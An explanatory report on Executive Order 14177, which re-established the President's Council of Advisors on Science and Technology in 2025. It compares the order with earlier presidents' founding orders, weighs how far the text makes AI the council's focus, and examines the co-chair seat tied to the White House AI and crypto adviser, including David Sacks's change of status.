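# Executive Order 14177 and the AI Role of President Trump's Science Advisory Council (PCAST)

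## What PCAST is and which order created the present one

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) gives the president of the United States analysis and recommendations. The president is free to ignore its advice, and the council has no power to make rules. Most of its members come from outside the federal government and serve without pay.

Every president since George H. W. Bush has set up a PCAST by executive order. Donald Trump created the present one through Executive Order 14177 of January 23, 2025, and appointed its first 13 members, mostly technology executives, on March 25, 2026. Its leaders describe it largely in terms of AI. David Sacks, then the White House "AI and crypto czar" and one of the council's two co-chairs, wrote on the day of the appointments that its advice would help ensure that America "leads—and wins—in artificial intelligence" and other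 new technologies, according to NTD's *Trump Appoints Major Tech Leaders to White House Council*. The order's remit is much wider, covering science, technology, education and innovation policy. How much of the focus on AI comes from the order rather than from the people who run the council depends partly on what Trump signed, when he signed it and how much he kept from earlier presidents' orders.

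### The offices around the council

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the permanent science office within the Executive Office of the President. Congress created it in 1976, so it does not need a new order from each president. It helps the president develop and carry out science policy. Its director is usually called the president's science adviser, according to AllGov's *Office of Science and Technology Policy*.

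The Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (APST) is on the president's own staff and doesn't need Senate confirmation, whereas the director of OSTP does. One person often holds both jobs. The physicist D. Allan Bromley did when he chaired the first PCAST, according to the White House announcement *Appointment of the Members of the President's Council of Advisors* (1990), from The American Presidency Project. The 2025 order allows for different people holding the two jobs, since the APST may add the US Chief Technology Officer to the council only "if also serving" as OSTP director.

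The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) has a name easily confused with PCAST's, but its job is to coordinate science policy across federal agencies. President Bill Clinton created it in 1993. Its members under *Executive Order 12881* (The American Presidency Project) include the president as chairman, the vice president, the head of NASA and the secretaries of departments such as defense, energy and commerce. They run agencies and can act on what they decide. PCAST gives the NSTC advice from outside government when asked.

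### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress because it relies on powers the president already has under the Constitution or existing statutes. The president can use those powers to create an advisory panel, decide who chairs it, tell departments to give it information and make one department pay its costs. The president cannot use them to change a statute or spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

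*Executive Order 14177* (2025), as published in the Federal Register, ends with standard limits. Agencies keep the authority the law gives them, they must carry out the order within applicable law and available appropriations, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The last limit matters in practice. Under the order the council "shall meet regularly", but it had no outside members for its first 14 months, and nobody could have used the order to sue for faster appointments.

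An executive order also cannot bind the next president, who can cancel it with another one. This is the main reason PCAST keeps starting afresh. Every founding order since Clinton's has also ended the council after two years unless the president extends it, so a PCAST needs renewal even within a single presidential term. Presidents usually renew it through an order, issued every second September, that continues a long list of advisory committees.

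### The line of founding orders

Presidential science panels are older than PCAST. In a post quoted by NTD, Michael Kratsios, the council's other co-chair, traced its tradition to Franklin Roosevelt in 1933, the year Roosevelt set up a Science Advisory Board. The boards of that period were short-lived, and AllGov notes that the next president often disbanded them. In 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Dwight Eisenhower gave scientists a firmer place in the White House with the President's Science Advisory Committee. Richard Nixon abolished it in 1973. Ronald Reagan's White House also had a science council, but it reported to the science adviser, not the president. The 1990 announcement therefore described PCAST as the first such group "in many years" to report directly to the president.

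Seven orders have founded a PCAST since then, counting the present one.

| President | Founding order | Signed | Time since taking office | Founding order revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | EO 12700 | January 19, 1990 | 12 months | none |
| Bill Clinton | EO 12882 | November 23, 1993 | 10 months | EO 12700 |
| George W. Bush | EO 13226 | September 30, 2001 | 8 months | EO 12882 |
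| Barack Obama | EO 13539 | April 21, 2010 | 15 months | EO 13226 |
| Donald Trump, first term | EO 13895 | October 22, 2019 | 33 months | EO 13539 |
| Joe Biden | EO 14007 | January 27, 2021 | 7 days | EO 13895 |
| Donald Trump, second term | EO 14177 | January 23, 2025 | 3 days | EO 14007 |

Each president from Clinton onward has revoked the previous order founding PCAST in the text of his own. Trump followed this practice when he revoked Biden's order in 2025. He had also revoked Obama's order in 2019, and Biden later revoked that 2019 order.

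The early history is more complicated than the table shows. The first council was due to end in June 1991, but Bush (1991) extended it to June 30, 1993, in *Executive Order 12768*. Clinton, who was president by then, let it expire, revived it later that year with a section of a general order on advisory committees, and replaced it in November. The new body had the same initials but was called a "Committee" instead of a "Council", as shown in the White House's *President's Committee of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (1993), which reproduces the order and its renewals. Clinton's last renewal ran to September 30, 2001. George W. Bush signed his own order that day, as The American Presidency Project's *Executive Order 13226* (2001) shows, and went back to "Council". This may be why some accounts start with him. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, credits him with defining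 PCAST's current form in 2001.

Later presidents varied in how quickly they acted. Obama revoked Bush's order 15 months into his presidency, in The American Presidency Project's *Executive Order 13539* (2010). Trump took nearly three years in his first term to revoke Obama's, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 13895* (2019). Biden took a week, and the White House's *Executive Order 14007* (2021) is dated January 27. His order is sometimes dated February 1, 2021, which is the day it was published.

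### When the present council began

The 2025 order has also been misdated, by more than a year. Trump signed it on Thursday, January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced the new council, its 24-member limit and its two co-chairs, and MeriTalk reported at the time that Trump had "rechartered" PCAST that Thursday. The Federal Register published the order on January 31 (90 Fed. Reg. 8643), but the council's two-year term ran from the date of signing.

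Section 6 of the order revoked Biden's EO 14007 "as amended" by an order of September 2023. It does not mention an earlier amendment, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14044* (2021), which raised the maximum size of the council to 32 in September 2021. The omission has no practical effect because EO 14044 only rewrote a sentence in EO 14007, which is now revoked.

The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026), dated March 25, 2026, describes the people Trump appointed that day as the council's "first members". He had signed the order 426 days earlier. By comparison, George H. W. Bush named his members two weeks after his founding order, and Biden announced most of his within eight months.

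The wrong date comes from news coverage of those appointments. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* reported that Trump had "established PCAST through an executive order on Wednesday". On that Wednesday, March 25, 2026, Trump appointed members to a council that already existed. The article also treats Sacks's role as co-chair as new, although the 2025 order had assigned it to the holder of his White House post 14 months earlier. One of the article's photographs shows Sacks watching Trump sign executive orders on January 23, 2025, the day Trump signed the order that created the present council.

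Leaving out the year can also mislead readers. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist*, wrote on March 30, 2026 that an executive order "in January" had established the council. The order was issued in January 2025, but readers will naturally assume January 2026. In reports from the same weeks, Zeitzer (2026), in *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology*, dated the order to January 2025 and the appointments to March 2026, and NTD gave the order's exact date.

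A later order confirms that EO 14177 created the present PCAST. EO 14354, which Trump signed on September 29, 2025, continues about twenty advisory committees, including PCAST, and lists EO 14177 as PCAST's founding order (Federal Register, 2025). The council therefore already existed in September 2025 and was not created in March 2026.

The order's references to AI predate Trump's choice of a group of AI and chip executives as members by 14 months. A reader who dates both to the same week might conclude that the text was written to suit the members. Much of the administration's AI policy also came before they were chosen. Fox Business lists the "Winning the AI Race" action plan of July 2025, with more than 90 federal policy initiatives, and a December 2025 order against state-level AI rules. Some of the future members may well have influenced these policies as company heads, but not as members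 of PCAST.

### Whether a later order changed the text

No later order appears to have amended the 2025 order. As of August 2026, the editors' notes on EO 14177 in the Federal Register (2025) recorded that it revokes EO 14007 and that EO 14354 continues it, but they listed no amendment. (The notes misnumber EO 14109, the 2023 order that amended Biden's, as EO 14009.) EO 14354 extends the council until September 30, 2027, without changing the wording of the 2025 order. By contrast, Biden's EO 14044, an actual amendment, names the sentence to be changed and supplies a new one.

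On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, describes it as a direction to departments and agencies about which term to use, and adds that some still use the old one. Such a direction would not by itself rewrite orders Trump had already signed, including EO 14177, which mentions artificial intelligence in its opening paragraph and has "AI" in the title of a co-chair. The council's legal basis is also unchanged, as the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), a web page from late October, still names EO 14177 as the order that established it.

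### The seven sections of the order

The 2025 order takes up less than three pages of the Federal Register.

1. Purpose. Trump gives his reasons for creating the council, and names AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology as the technologies of a "new frontier". The section assigns no duties.
2. Establishment. This creates the council, limits it to 24 members and makes the APST and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto its co-chairs.
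3. Functions. Here are the council's actual duties, including two advisory roles that come from acts of Congress on computing and nanotechnology.
4. Administration. Agencies must give the council information when the co-chairs ask for it, and the Department of Energy pays its costs. The section also deals with subcommittees, security clearances, travel expenses and the president's duties under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the statute on outside advisory panels.
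5. Termination. The council ends after two years unless the president extends it.
6. Revocation. This cancels Biden's order.
7. General provisions. These are the standard legal limits on what the order can do.

Biden's order also has seven sections, in the same sequence and with the same headings except for the first, which Biden called "Policy". Much of the text is the same too. Section 4 follows Biden's almost word for word, except that the co-chairs together now hold powers that Biden gave to the science adviser alone, such as requesting security clearances for members. The founding orders of Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all had OSTP pay for the council, but Obama moved the cost to the Department of Energy in December 2011 by amending his own order, and Trump and Biden kept it there. Trump's larger changes are in the first three sections, which set out what the council is for, who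 leads it and what it must advise on.

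## What the order asks the council to advise on, and where AI comes in

The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14177 refers to AI three times. In Section 1, on the order's purpose, Trump includes "artificial intelligence" among his examples of important technologies. "AI" appears twice in Section 2, both times in the title of one of the co-chairs. Section 3, on the council's duties, does not mention AI.

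### The purpose section

The purpose section has two paragraphs of similar length on different subjects. One is about technological competition. Trump begins with Edison's lightbulb, the Wright brothers and Neil Armstrong, then describes a "new frontier" of technologies such as AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology. (A quantum computer uses the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than an ordinary computer can.) He argues that breakthroughs in these fields could create new industries and change the global balance of power. Because other countries are racing to exploit them, he calls it a national security imperative for the United States to have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He expects this to come from entrepreneurs, private companies and stronger research institutions. He is concerned about a competitor getting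 ahead and does not discuss risks from the technologies themselves.

In the other paragraph, on how scientists work, Trump writes that "ideological dogmas" in science, medicine and technology put group identity above individual achievement, enforce conformity and bring politics into the scientific method. He blames them for eroding public trust and weakening American competitiveness. The passage reads as an attack on diversity policies in research, although he names no policy or institution.

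Only the last sentence of the section is about the council. Trump writes that the council's job is to bring together "the brightest minds from academia, industry, and government" and chart a path for American leadership "in science and technology". That sentence doesn't single out any technology.

### The functions section

Under Section 3, the council must advise the president on "science, technology, education, and innovation policy". It must also give him the scientific and technical information he needs for policy on the American economy, the American worker, national and homeland security, "and other topics".

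These sentences cover two kinds of advice. One is about policy toward science and technology, such as how much the government should spend on AI research. The other is about scientific knowledge that bears on other policy decisions. For example, a president considering a new program for unemployed workers might ask the council which jobs AI can already do, even though the program itself is labor policy.

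The rest of the section mostly covers how the council should work. It must meet regularly, answer requests from the president or the co-chairs, and collect ideas from outside groups, including universities, companies, national laboratories and nonprofits. It must also advise the NSTC and fill the two roles that Congress created.

This remit is broad enough to include AI, along with vaccines, fusion power and the teaching of mathematics. Organizations that summarized the order tended to notice its breadth. The American Educational Research Association's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) describes a council that advises on matters affecting the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Institute of Education Sciences. In *Rechartering the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, a short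 summary by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies labor, AI appears only in the co-chair's title.

### How much legal weight a purpose section has

Lawyers separate the operative parts of a legal text, which create duties and powers, from the introductory parts, which give reasons for them. When an operative clause is ambiguous, a court may use the introduction to decide what the author meant. But it will not normally use the introduction to add a duty the operative clauses leave out, or to narrow one they state clearly.

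The rest of the order needs little clarification from its introduction, Section 1. AI is a technology, so the council can advise on AI policy whether or not Section 1 mentions it. The council can also advise on sciences that Section 1 doesn't give as examples, such as climate science. Nor does the call for "dominance" bind the members. If they concluded that another aim mattered more, such as cooperation with allies, they could tell the president so and still be doing what Section 3 asks.

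Nobody is likely to argue about this in court, since the order creates no enforceable rights. In practice, the president and the co-chairs decide what the order means when they choose topics for the council. The purpose section, Section 1, is a good guide to what Trump wanted when he signed it, which gives it political weight. An official choosing between a study of AI chips and a study of river pollution would easily see that the chip study fits Section 1 better, but could still choose the pollution study.

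The orders that founded George W. Bush's council in 2001 and Obama's in 2010 have no purpose section. Both start with the council's membership, according to the copies from The American Presidency Project (Bush) and the U.S. Government Publishing Office (Obama). Biden's order opens with a two-sentence section about basing decisions on evidence. Unlike Trump's opening section, it includes an instruction to officials, who "shall seek" the best available scientific advice, according to the White House text. None of the three earlier orders opens with a list of technologies, so the absence of AI from their openings is weak evidence of how much those presidents cared about it.

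### The scope clause since 2001

The scope clause allows a fairer comparison because every order has one. The table shows which subjects each president named in his.

| Subject named | Bush, 2001 | Obama, 2010 | Trump, 2019 | Biden, 2021 | Trump, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology policy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Innovation policy | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Education | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
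| The economy | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Workers | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| National and homeland security | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Energy | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| The environment | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Public health | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Racial equity | no | no | no | yes | no |
| "Other topics" | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI | no | no | no | no | no |

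In a single line, Bush directed the council to advise on "science and technology policy" through a federal official. Obama added innovation and, more importantly, a list of areas in which scientific information should inform policy. He also wrote that the council would advise him directly when it met with him, a provision neither Trump nor Biden repeated.

Most of the changes since 2010 have been to Obama's list of subjects. In 2019 Trump removed energy, the environment and public health, and added "the American worker". He also made education one of the policy fields on which the council must advise. In 2021 Biden restored the three subjects, changed "the American worker" to "worker empowerment" and added racial equity. In 2025 Trump went back to his 2019 clause, and its two sentences, 49 words in all, match the 2019 order in the Federal Register word for word.

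Trump dropped four of Biden's subjects: energy, the environment, public health and racial equity. He kept education and homeland security, and he kept workers in different words. Education arguably became more prominent, since Biden had only included it among the areas that scientific information should inform. FedScoop's *Trump re-establishes PCAST, says it will pursue science without 'ideological agendas'*, published when Trump signed the order, could make the change seem larger than it was, because it set his list beside some of Biden's subjects, including the environment, racial equity, education, homeland security and worker empowerment.

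Racial equity is the only one of the four that began with Biden. The others go back to Obama, and Trump had already removed them once, so their absence in 2025 is weak evidence of a new plan to make room for AI. The council can still study them, since public health involves plenty of science and the clause still ends with "other topics". But its founding order no longer has a line that a member could cite when arguing for a study of, say, air pollution.

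Harvey (2025), in *Trump signals AI focus for science advisory council*, predicted the day after the signing that climate and environmental science would "take a back seat" to AI. That may well be right, but the article's evidence is about who would run the council. Sacks and Kratsios were to lead it, and Lynne Parker, the founding director of the White House's national AI office, was to be its executive director. The scope clause alone would not have supported the prediction.

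### What Trump kept from 2019 and from Biden

The purpose section also draws a good deal from the 2019 order, although Trump did not copy it word for word. In that order, which he signed three years before the release of ChatGPT, he had already called AI and quantum information science emerging technologies "on the horizon". He also wrote of fierce global competition and the need to free private companies to innovate and so ensure "American technological dominance".

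In 2025 Trump added advanced biotechnology to the examples and strengthened the language about dominance. He also dropped some gentler passages, including one on partnerships between government, industry and universities and one on technologies with "American values at their core". The paragraph on ideological dogmas is the largest addition, and nothing in the 2019 order resembles it. The new material in the 2025 purpose section is therefore more about the culture of science than about AI.

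Much of the functions section after the scope clause comes from Biden's order. Biden added tribal governments and foundations to the 2019 list of groups to consult, which already included state and local governments, and the 2025 list is identical to his. The wording on advice to the NSTC also comes from his order. Whoever drafted the 2025 order seems to have started with Biden's Section 3 and put the 2019 scope clause at the top.

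Readers in 2019 took that clause as broad, not as an instruction to concentrate on AI. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration Executive Order Reestablishes the President's Council of Advisors* called it "a broad mandate". Trump's first seven appointees still had substantial experience between them in industrial research, AI and quantum information science, according to *Trump Reconstitutes the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (Thomas and Ambrose, 2019). The same 49 words have therefore applied to two councils with AI expertise, though they did not require it of either.

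### The computing role under the 1991 act

The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 requires the president to have an advisory committee on networking and information technology. The 2025 order gives this job to PCAST, which does it under the name "President's Innovation and Technology Advisory Committee."

The committee's main subject is a federal program for computing research. Agencies such as the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA and the National Science Foundation take part in it, and the director of OSTP sets its goals and divides it into subject areas. Under the current text of the act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, the committee must give the director an independent assessment of:

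- the program's progress
- whether the program needs revising
- the balance between its parts, including their funding
- whether the research is helping to keep the United States ahead in networking and information technology
- any other issue the director identifies

It must also evaluate the program's management and report to one committee in each house of Congress at least once every three fiscal years.

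The section of the act that sets up the program and the committee does not mention AI, but it covers much of what AI developers rely on, including the most powerful computers, algorithms and "big data". The director of OSTP can also make AI one of the program's subject areas, and the committee must then consider it when assessing the balance of funding. Alternatively, the director can raise AI as an "other issue".

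In some ways these duties give PCAST a firmer role in AI than the scope clause does. They come from a statute, so a president cannot abolish them by executive order, although he could give them to a different committee. The committee's advice also gets more attention than PCAST's ordinary advice, which the president can ignore without explanation. Agencies must ask for the committee's recommendations when they write their strategic plans for the program, and must send it the finished plans. Each year the director must also analyze, in a report to Congress, how far the program has followed the committee's recommendations.

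This role covers only a small part of AI policy, though, because the 1991 act is about how the government plans and pays for its own computing research. The committee's standing duties do not cover the regulation of AI companies, the safety of their products or the loss of jobs to AI. The director could ask about these under the heading of other issues, but the president and the co-chairs can already ask PCAST about them under Section 3 of the order. The role also predates the current interest in AI. Obama, Trump in his first term, and Biden all assigned it to their councils.

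PCAST is a slightly awkward choice for this committee. The act calls for "non-Federal members", including representatives of libraries and network providers, and requires each chair to meet the qualifications for membership, but both of PCAST's co-chairs hold White House posts. The act also allows a chair of the committee to be a member of PCAST, which suggests that Congress expected two separate bodies. Trump's order does not address the problem. The co-chairs may appoint up to two vice chairs from the outside members, and one of those could lead the computing work, but the order does not require it.

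### The nanotechnology role under the 2003 act

PCAST's other statutory role is to serve as the National Nanotechnology Advisory Panel. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a meter. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 requires the president to "establish or designate" a panel to advise on the federal research program in this field, so he may use an existing body. Most of the panel's members must come from universities and industry.

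The panel's duties, set out in a later part of *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, resemble those of the computing committee. It must follow trends in the science and assess the program's progress, management and balance of funding, whether the program needs revising, and whether it is helping to keep the United States in the lead. The panel must also judge whether the program deals adequately with societal, ethical, legal, environmental and workforce concerns, a duty that has no equivalent in the computing act. The panel must report to the president and Congress every four years. Before Congress changed the law in 2017, the panel had to report to the president at least every two fiscal years.

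This role gives the council no special reason to study AI. If anything, it leaves less time for AI, because it requires a council of AI enthusiasts to spend some time on another technology. It also restores environmental questions to the council's required work, though only for this field, after Trump left them out of the scope clause.

### Whether the text makes AI the council's main subject

The best textual evidence for an AI-centered mandate is an operative provision in Section 2, where Trump reserves one of the two co-chair seats for the White House adviser on AI and crypto. The orders of 2001, 2010, 2019 and 2021 had nothing like it. The purpose section adds some support by listing AI first among its examples and quantum computing second. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* reported in 2026 that AI and quantum information also take the first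 two places on the administration's list of research priorities, so an official who knows that list will probably see the order's examples as deliberate.

However, AI, biotechnology and quantum computing are still only examples. Trump treats all three the same way, and the sentence about dominance applies to each of them. Half of the purpose section is about other things. Most importantly, the council's duties would be the same without the words "artificial intelligence" in the order.

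The record of Biden's council also suggests that a PCAST can work on AI even if its founding order doesn't mention AI. Biden's order never mentions it, yet PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) show that his council met in April 2024 to discuss and consider approving a report to the president on using AI in research, titled "Supercharging Research".

Congress has given another advisory committee an explicit AI mandate. A law of January 1, 2021, now in the U.S. Code under the title *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, required the secretary of commerce to create a committee of that name to advise the president and the federal office that coordinates AI research. The law lists 13 subjects for its advice. They include American competitiveness in AI, progress toward artificial general intelligence, the effects of AI on workers, legal responsibility when an AI system breaks the law,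 and cooperation with allies. The committee's members must represent a broad range of backgrounds, including civil rights and disability rights organizations, and it must have a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement that considers bias and facial recognition. PCAST's order has no comparable list of subjects, for AI or any other field.

The order allows the council's leaders to make AI its main subject, and gives one of them an obvious reason to do so, but does not require it. A council that spent two years on biotechnology and its two statutory reviews, and produced nothing about AI, would have done everything Section 3 requires, unless someone with the power to make requests had asked it about AI. Working only on AI would also be within the scope clause, but the council would eventually fall behind on nanotechnology.

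### How the White House has described the council's focus

The White House has usually described the council's subject as "emerging technologies" in general. In the fact sheet it published with the order in January 2025, it said the council would promote American competitiveness in "critical and emerging technologies". The fact sheet mentions AI in the co-chair's title and in a list of achievements from Trump's first term, such as the American AI Initiative, but not in the description of what the council would do.

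The order asks the council for advice, but the fact sheet says the council would also "champion bold investments in innovation" and the removal of bureaucratic barriers, which sounds more like campaigning for conclusions the White House had already reached. The fact sheet also repeats the complaint about ideology, which FedScoop put in its headline. Harvey's headline that same week was about AI. Both were fair accounts of the news, but the complaint about ideology was in the documents, while the focus on AI was largely an inference from the choice of leaders.

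When Trump appointed the first members in March 2026, the White House said more specifically that the council would focus on the opportunities and challenges that emerging technologies create for the American workforce. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Kratsios used nearly the same words in a post that day and added that the council would consider how the country could continue to lead in innovation. Neither statement names AI. Both are close to the functions section, where "the American worker" is one of the few subjects Trump lists. Much of the public debate about technology and jobs is about AI, so it was surely a large part of what they had in mind, but robots and new energy industries would also fit the description.

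Sacks described the council differently. His post about winning in AI "and other cutting-edge technologies" put AI first and did not mention workers in the sentence that Taylor quotes. This is much closer to the order's purpose section, which describes a race against competitors. He spoke more broadly to Fox Business, saying that Trump wanted to keep up the pace "on everything tech", but that still omits much of what the order covers, including education and any science without an obvious use in technology.

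Reporters tended to follow Sacks's emphasis. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) introduced the council as a body to help guide policy on "AI and other key technologies". A critic quoted by Scientific American said that the members' expertise was "narrowly focused on AI, quantum and nuclear fusion". These are reasonable descriptions of the people Trump chose and of what one co-chair wanted from them, but they would be too narrow as descriptions of the order.

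In late October 2026 the White House still described the council's task in general terms, as making recommendations on "strengthening American leadership in science and technology". That same month Trump's administration created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that asked the council for a report on AI risk, a subject that does not appear in the order's purpose section.

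## The two co-chairs and the seat reserved for the AI adviser

On December 5, 2024, seven weeks before he signed the 2025 order, Trump announced that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, would lead PCAST and also serve as his AI and crypto czar, a new position, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024). Trump had not yet said who would run OSTP, although its director typically chairs or co-chairs PCAST, as McKenzie (2024) pointed out in *Tech VC to be Trump’s PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto ‘Czar’*.

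Trump's order ties Sacks's role as co-chair of the council to his job as AI and crypto czar. Section 2 makes the APST and the "Special Advisor for AI & Crypto", the czar's formal title, members and co-chairs of the council. Because the section names offices rather than people, whoever holds either office gets the seat without a separate appointment. The president appoints the other members from outside the federal government, except for the US Chief Technology Officer, whom the APST may add. The co-chairs may choose up to two vice chairs from among the outside members to help them lead and organize the council.

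The order does not create the Special Advisor's post or describe its duties. Neither this post nor the APST's needs Senate confirmation, as McKenzie notes, so Trump can fill both co-chair seats himself. He can also leave the AI post empty, rename it or abolish it, and the order does not provide for any of those cases.

### What the co-chairs can do

The co-chairs' most important power is to put questions to the council. Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, requires the council to respond when the president or the co-chairs ask for "information, analysis, evaluation, or advice". A co-chair who wants a study of AI chip exports can request it without going through the president. The members can also take up a subject on their own, because their general duty to advise the president does not depend on a request.

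When the co-chairs ask, the heads of departments and agencies must also give the council the information it needs on scientific and technological matters, as far as the law permits. Suppose some members wanted unpublished Department of Energy estimates of how much electricity data centers will use. The department could refuse an informal request from those members, but it would find a request from the co-chairs much harder to refuse.

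The co-chairs may request security clearances for members who lack them so that those members can work on classified subjects. They cannot grant the clearances, because a separate 1995 order on access to classified information governs that decision. Clearances could matter a good deal for AI because some of the evidence on foreign programs and cyberattacks is secret.

The council must consult the co-chairs when it sets up subcommittees and technical groups, but it does not need their approval. Members would probably still hesitate to create a group that both co-chairs opposed.

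The order refers to "the Co-Chairs" in the plural throughout and does not specify whether one of them can make a request alone or what happens if they disagree. Presumably they would take a serious disagreement to the president.

### Outside co-chairs under earlier presidents

Most earlier presidents had someone from outside the government share the leadership of PCAST. The table compares the founding orders since Clinton's.

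| Founding order | Chair or co-chairs from the government | Co-chairs from outside | Vice chairs from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1993 | APST | one | no provision |
| George W. Bush, 2001 | a federal official chosen by the president | one | no provision |
| Obama, 2010 | APST | one or two | no provision |
| Trump, 2019 | OSTP director | none | no provision |
| Biden, 2021 | APST | one or two | up to three |
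| Trump, 2025 | APST and Special Advisor for AI and Crypto | none | up to two |

Biden's order, like Obama's, required the president to name at least one outside member as co-chair alongside the science adviser. Trump's 2025 order also provided for co-chairs but gave both seats to members of his staff. FedScoop noted the difference when he signed it.

Trump had already dropped the outside co-chair in 2019. His order that year made the director of OSTP, Kelvin Droegemeier, the only chair, as Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported at the time. The 2025 order is therefore less of a break with Trump's own earlier practice than with Biden's. It gives outsiders a slightly larger role than the 2019 order did, since they can now be vice chairs. It also adds a second official as co-chair, whose job is to advise on two particular technologies.

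### What changes when outsiders can only be vice chairs

The outsiders lose less formal power than the table suggests. Under the White House text of Biden's order, only the president and the science adviser could ask the council questions, and only the science adviser could request clearances. The outside co-chairs did share the power to request information from agencies, which Biden gave to "the PCAST Co-Chairs" as a group. Obama and George W. Bush had done the same. Under the 2025 order, no outside member has that power, and a vice chair who wants an agency's data has to go through a White House official.

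Biden chose his outside co-chairs himself, so the science adviser could not remove them. Under the 2025 order, the co-chairs choose the vice chairs and may choose none. The White House's March 2026 list of appointees names no vice chair. A vice chair who wanted to publish an unwelcome finding would be in a weak position, because he would owe the job to the officials whose policies he was criticizing.

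The main argument for an outside co-chair is that the council advises the president on policies that the APST and the AI adviser help to write. If those two also choose the council's questions, they can avoid the ones likely to produce awkward answers. An outside co-chair can't force a study on them, but can raise the subject with the president as the APST's equal, and can resign publicly if the council's work is being held back.

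Having two co-chairs who work in the White House can also make the council more useful, because they can ask for studies that bear on decisions the president is about to make. Advice has little value if nobody in the White House wants it. An outside co-chair would not necessarily be independent either, since the president picks that person too. Without one, the council depends more on its leaders' good faith, but it need not repeat their views. The order does not stop members from disagreeing with the co-chairs, and it gives the co-chairs no veto over the council's advice.

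### Kratsios's offices

Michael Kratsios clearly holds one of the seats because, as Zeitzer reports, he is APST, the office the order names. He is also director of OSTP and was US Chief Technology Officer in Trump's first term.

Kratsios's other offices also give him a role in requesting or receiving some of the council's work. The APST manages the NSTC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019), so when the NSTC asks PCAST for advice, he can be involved in both the request and the reply. He also co-chairs the council that must write the independent assessment required by the 1991 computing act, and he receives that assessment as OSTP director.

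This overlap existed before the 2025 order, because it arises whenever one person is both the science adviser and the head of OSTP. But under Obama's and Biden's orders, an outside co-chair could lead an assessment of the science adviser's own program, while under the 2025 order the other co-chair was supposed to be another White House official.

### How Sacks lost one title and kept the other

Sacks already had the title of PCAST chairman two months before Trump appointed any outside members. An Associated Press photo caption in Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026) gives him that title at a panel in Davos on January 20, 2026.

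On March 25, 2026, the White House announced that the council "will be co-chaired by David Sacks and Michael Kratsios", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The quoted passage does not give their offices. That day, a senior adviser to the president told Fox Business that Sacks would continue as czar while taking on the broader role: "David will always be his crypto and AI czar."

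The next day Sacks told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee was over. Such employees are temporary federal workers who may keep private work under adapted ethics rules. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) had reported that Sacks would have this status and could serve at most 130 days a year, paid or unpaid. Bose, who covered the interview for Reuters, reported that he was a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he had co-founded in 2017.

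The 130-day limit applies to days worked in a 12-month period, not to the length of the appointment, as Bose explains. Because Sacks did not work his days consecutively, he could stay in the job for more than a year. Spread over a year, 130 days is two and a half days a week.

It is not clear how Sacks counted his days toward the limit. He left 14 months after the inauguration. If he had received a new allowance of days in January 2026, he could not have used it up by March 26, because only 65 days had passed. He may have been counting the previous 12 months on a rolling basis, or all his days since the start, but none of these reports gives his count. Because the limit applies to a 12-month period, it need not bar him permanently, and Trump could perhaps give him the job again later.

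Sacks gave up the office as well as the nickname "czar." *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026), an article reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, reports that he was "therefore no longer" the president's Special Advisor on AI and Crypto, the office named in the order. An administration official confirmed to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that he was no longer czar and would now co-chair PCAST with Kratsios.

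Two weeks later, Zeitzer still described Sacks as Special Advisor and explained that he and Kratsios were co-chairs "per the Executive Order", which had been true until March 26. By June, Moriarty (2026) was calling him the former czar in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. But CBS News called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" in the headline of *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, from about September 2026. That description fits someone who co-chairs a presidential council and talks about AI, so it does not show that he still held the office.

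### Whether Sacks can be co-chair without the office

The plainest reading of the order is that the seat belongs to whoever is Special Advisor, because Trump wrote that the Special Advisor "shall serve" as co-chair. Sacks no longer holds that office, so on this reading his seat became vacant on March 26, 2026, and Kratsios has been the only co-chair since, unless someone else has become Special Advisor. Sacks's membership would have ended too, because it also came from the office, and he was not among the 13 people on the White House's list of appointees. Trump could appoint him as an ordinary member, since he now works outside the government and the council has room. The co-chairs could then make him a vice chair, but not a co-chair.

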